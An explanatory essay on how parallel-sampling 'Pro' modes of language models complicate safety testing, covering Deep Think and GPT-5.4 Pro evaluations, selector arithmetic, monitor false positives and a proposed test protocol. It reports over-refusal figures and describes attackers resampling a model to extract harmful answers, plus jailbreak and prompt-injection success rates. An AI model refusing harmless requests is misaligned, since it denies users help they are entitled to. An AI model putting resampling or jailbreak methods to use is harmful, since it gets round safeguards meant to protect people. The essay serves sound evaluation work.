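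### Google's comparison of Deep Think and 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) includes safety tests of Deep Think itself, which uses "parallel thinking" to explore several hypotheses at once. The table shows how its automated test results differed from those of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Test | Change | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, text prompts | −16.3% | Fewer policy violations |
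| Safety, several languages | −1.0% | Slightly fewer violations |
| Safety, image prompts | +2.1% | Slightly more violations, which Google calls "non egregious" |
| Tone of refusals | +16.3% | Better tone |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | −9.9% | Worse, with more over-refusal |

A negative number means an improvement in the safety rows but a decline in the last row. Google defines a positive number as an improvement for tone and instruction following. It does not define the sign for the safety tests, but it concludes that Deep Think did better than 2.5 Pro on content safety, which makes sense only if a negative number means fewer violations.

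Google describes the figures as absolute changes. If that means percentage points, 2.5 Pro's responses must have broken the policies on at least 16.3% of the text prompts, which suggests a deliberately difficult test. Google doesn't give either product's violation rate, so Deep Think's could be close to zero or quite high.

On text, Deep Think seems more cautious than 2.5 Pro. It broke the policies less often but sometimes refused harmless requests, which Google counts as a failure to follow instructions. A selector that favoured refusals could produce this pattern, but so could Deep Think's further reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. Such training can change when a model refuses, even if it includes no harmful prompts. Google compared only the two finished products. To isolate the effect of parallel thinking, it would need to run the further-trained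 model with a single line of reasoning.

To assess dangerous capabilities, Google ran its full set of tests on Deep Think instead of using 2.5 Pro as a proxy, because of what it called "exceptional differences" between the two. When experts asked about biological, radiological and nuclear topics, Deep Think often gave more detailed answers than earlier models had given to the same prompts, and some were more accurate. Google decided that Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for help with these kinds of weapons, and added safeguards. A harmful answer from Deep Think might therefore be more useful to an attacker than one from 2.5 Pro, though a safety test would count each as one violation.

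### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro but published a system card only for Thinking. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), two researchers argued that Pro was probably the best system in the world for several risky kinds of work, including biological research, and said they could find no public safety tests of it. They noticed the problem by accident, after spending $6,000 to run a biology benchmark on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking and getting noticeably higher scores. They considered it very unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's other safeguards still applied. They were mainly concerned that outsiders could not tell how capable the system was.

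Readers replied that Pro is probably the same model with extra software that collects several chains of reasoning and selects the best. They argued that a model's safety tests should already show that it is safe to release even if a malicious user builds software around it, so OpenAI's own software should not make it unsafe. The researchers accepted that Pro probably works this way but still wanted separate tests because the full system is more capable than the model alone in areas relevant to catastrophic risk.

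The reply is most convincing when applied to determined attackers. Anyone with access to the underlying model can ask the same question 20 times and keep the most useful answer, so Pro would not give them a new way around refusals. But a safety test that scores one answer per prompt does not measure what an attacker could get from 20. The reply also barely covers ordinary users, who receive whatever answer Pro selects, or whether Pro refuses more harmless requests.

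Seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 release, OpenAI published the GPT-5.5 card, which explains when the company tests Pro separately. It is unclear whether the criticism influenced it.

### When single-sample results are a good proxy

Results for the underlying model predict the full system's refusals well if the candidates nearly always agree, as the Claude models' answers did in the protein-design tests, or if the selector's choice doesn't depend on whether a candidate refuses. Otherwise, the system refuses more or less often than the underlying model, depending on whether its scorer rates refusals above or below other answers.

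Published averages don't show which situation applies. On OpenAI's difficult prompts about violent illicit behaviour, GPT-5.5 avoided unsafe output 97.9% of the time, so 2.1% of its answers were unsafe. Suppose that Pro drew eight independent candidates (the number is an assumption) and returned one. The table shows how often it would return an unsafe answer under the two most extreme selectors.

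| How the 2.1% is spread | Selector always prefers unsafe answers | Selector always prefers safe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt has a 2.1% risk | 15.6% | almost 0% |
| 4.2% of prompts have a 50% risk | 4.2% | under 0.1% |
| 2.1% of prompts have a 100% risk | 2.1% | 2.1% |

The same published score is therefore compatible with an unsafe rate anywhere from almost zero to 15.6%, which is the maximum for eight independent candidates however the risk is spread across prompts. The true rate is probably much closer to 2.1%, because real selectors are less extreme and evidence from open models suggests that the risk is concentrated in a minority of prompts.

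These limits assume that Pro returns a candidate unchanged. If it instead writes a new answer from several drafts, it could combine partial answers into one more complete and more dangerous than any of them. It could also add a warning from one draft to an otherwise harmful answer. Single-sample tests would not reveal either effect.

Safeguards outside the model also complicate testing. OpenAI's monitoring for GPT-5.5 sends security-related content to a second model, which blocks high-risk responses. Suppose a system generates eight candidates and this monitor wrongly flags 1% of answers to harmless requests, independently for each candidate. It would block about 1% of those requests if it checked only the final answer, almost none if it discarded each flagged candidate, and 7.7% if it stopped the whole request whenever it flagged any candidate. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*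 (2026), the company runs its disallowed-content tests without system-level safeguards, so those tests cannot detect such differences.

### What newer cards add

Several recent changes to OpenAI's testing could help measure the effect of a Pro setting. For GPT-5.6, the company began reporting how results change with reasoning effort instead of giving one score per model. Plotting results against the number of parallel candidates in the same way would show whether refusals rise, fall or change direction as candidates are added.

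OpenAI also tests models on past ChatGPT conversations by replacing the last answer with one from the new model. It piloted this method with GPT-5.4 Thinking. In the GPT-5.6 family, it used the method only on Sol, the flagship model, and estimated that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy. OpenAI could use the same conversations to compare a model with its Pro setting.

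In the jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, an attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model succeeds only if it never gives unsafe help. This resembles the worst case for best-of-n, in which the selector returns a harmful answer whenever any sample contains one. However, the attacker can change the prompt between attempts, while a parallel system answers the same prompt each time. The security company Gray Swan used a similar measure for prompt injection. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

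OpenAI also measured how safely Astra handles harmful requests and how helpful it is on legitimate ones, and reported improvements on both over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5. Comparing Astra with its Pro setting in the same way would tell us more about the effect of answer selection. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists GPT-6 Astra Pro as available on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans but doesn't describe how Pro selects an answer.

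OpenAI tests parallel systems for dangerous capabilities. In one cybersecurity evaluation, it let Astra use up to 64 subagents, which are copies that work on parts of a task. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and built a working attack on the official release. The test measured what the system could do but did not compare refusals with and without the subagents.

### A minimal test

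A basic test of a Pro setting would compare it with the underlying model on the same prompts:

1. Choose a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, including harmless prompts that sound dangerous.
2. Run each prompt several times through the underlying model, returning one sample each time, and several times through the full system. Keep the model version, instructions, tools and reasoning effort the same.
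3. Label each result as a refusal, partial compliance, full compliance or an abstention. Count timeouts and blocked requests as abstentions, but record the cause.
4. Hide which system produced each answer from the graders, and don't use the system's own selector as a grader. Have people check a sample of the labels.
5. Report harmful compliance and over-refusal separately, as shares of all requests, along with the number of prompts on which each system did better.

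Leaving out abstentions could reverse the result. Suppose the underlying model refuses 50 of 1,000 harmless requests, or 5%, while the full system returns nothing for 100 of the 1,000 and refuses 30 of the other 900. If the tester ignores the abstentions, over-refusal seems to fall to 3.3%, even though 13% of requests get no help. This could happen in practice, since Google lists occasional timeouts among Deep Think's limitations.

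The harmful prompts need to be difficult because violations in ordinary use are too rare to compare systems with a small sample. If the underlying model gives unsafe answers to 2.1% of the prompts, detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 1,100 prompts, with one answer from each system. OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's answers in ordinary conversations would violate its harassment policy. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 42,000 conversations. Both estimates assume an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level.

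A tester could save money by first finding the prompts on which the underlying model gives mixed answers, since selection can change the results most on those. The tester should then measure the baseline on new samples, because some prompts will have looked mixed only by chance. The tester should also keep some prompts that the model refused every time. A prompt with a 99% chance of refusal will produce 20 refusals in a row 82% of the time, but a selector that favours compliance could still pick the rare harmful answer.

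A developer can also save all the candidates and grade one chosen at random. Comparing that candidate with the returned answer shows the effect of selection, and comparing it with an ordinary single sample shows the effect of anything else the Pro setting changes, such as longer reasoning. For Deep Think, this would separate the effects of further training from those of selection, provided the product returns one of its candidates unchanged.

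Outsiders usually see only the final answer, so they can compare the two products but not explain any difference between them. They could also imitate Pro by drawing several answers from the underlying model and having a judge model choose one. This would show whether the model's refusals vary enough between samples for selection to matter, but not how selection affects Pro's refusals, because OpenAI's selector may use different criteria and may have access to reasoning that outsiders cannot see.
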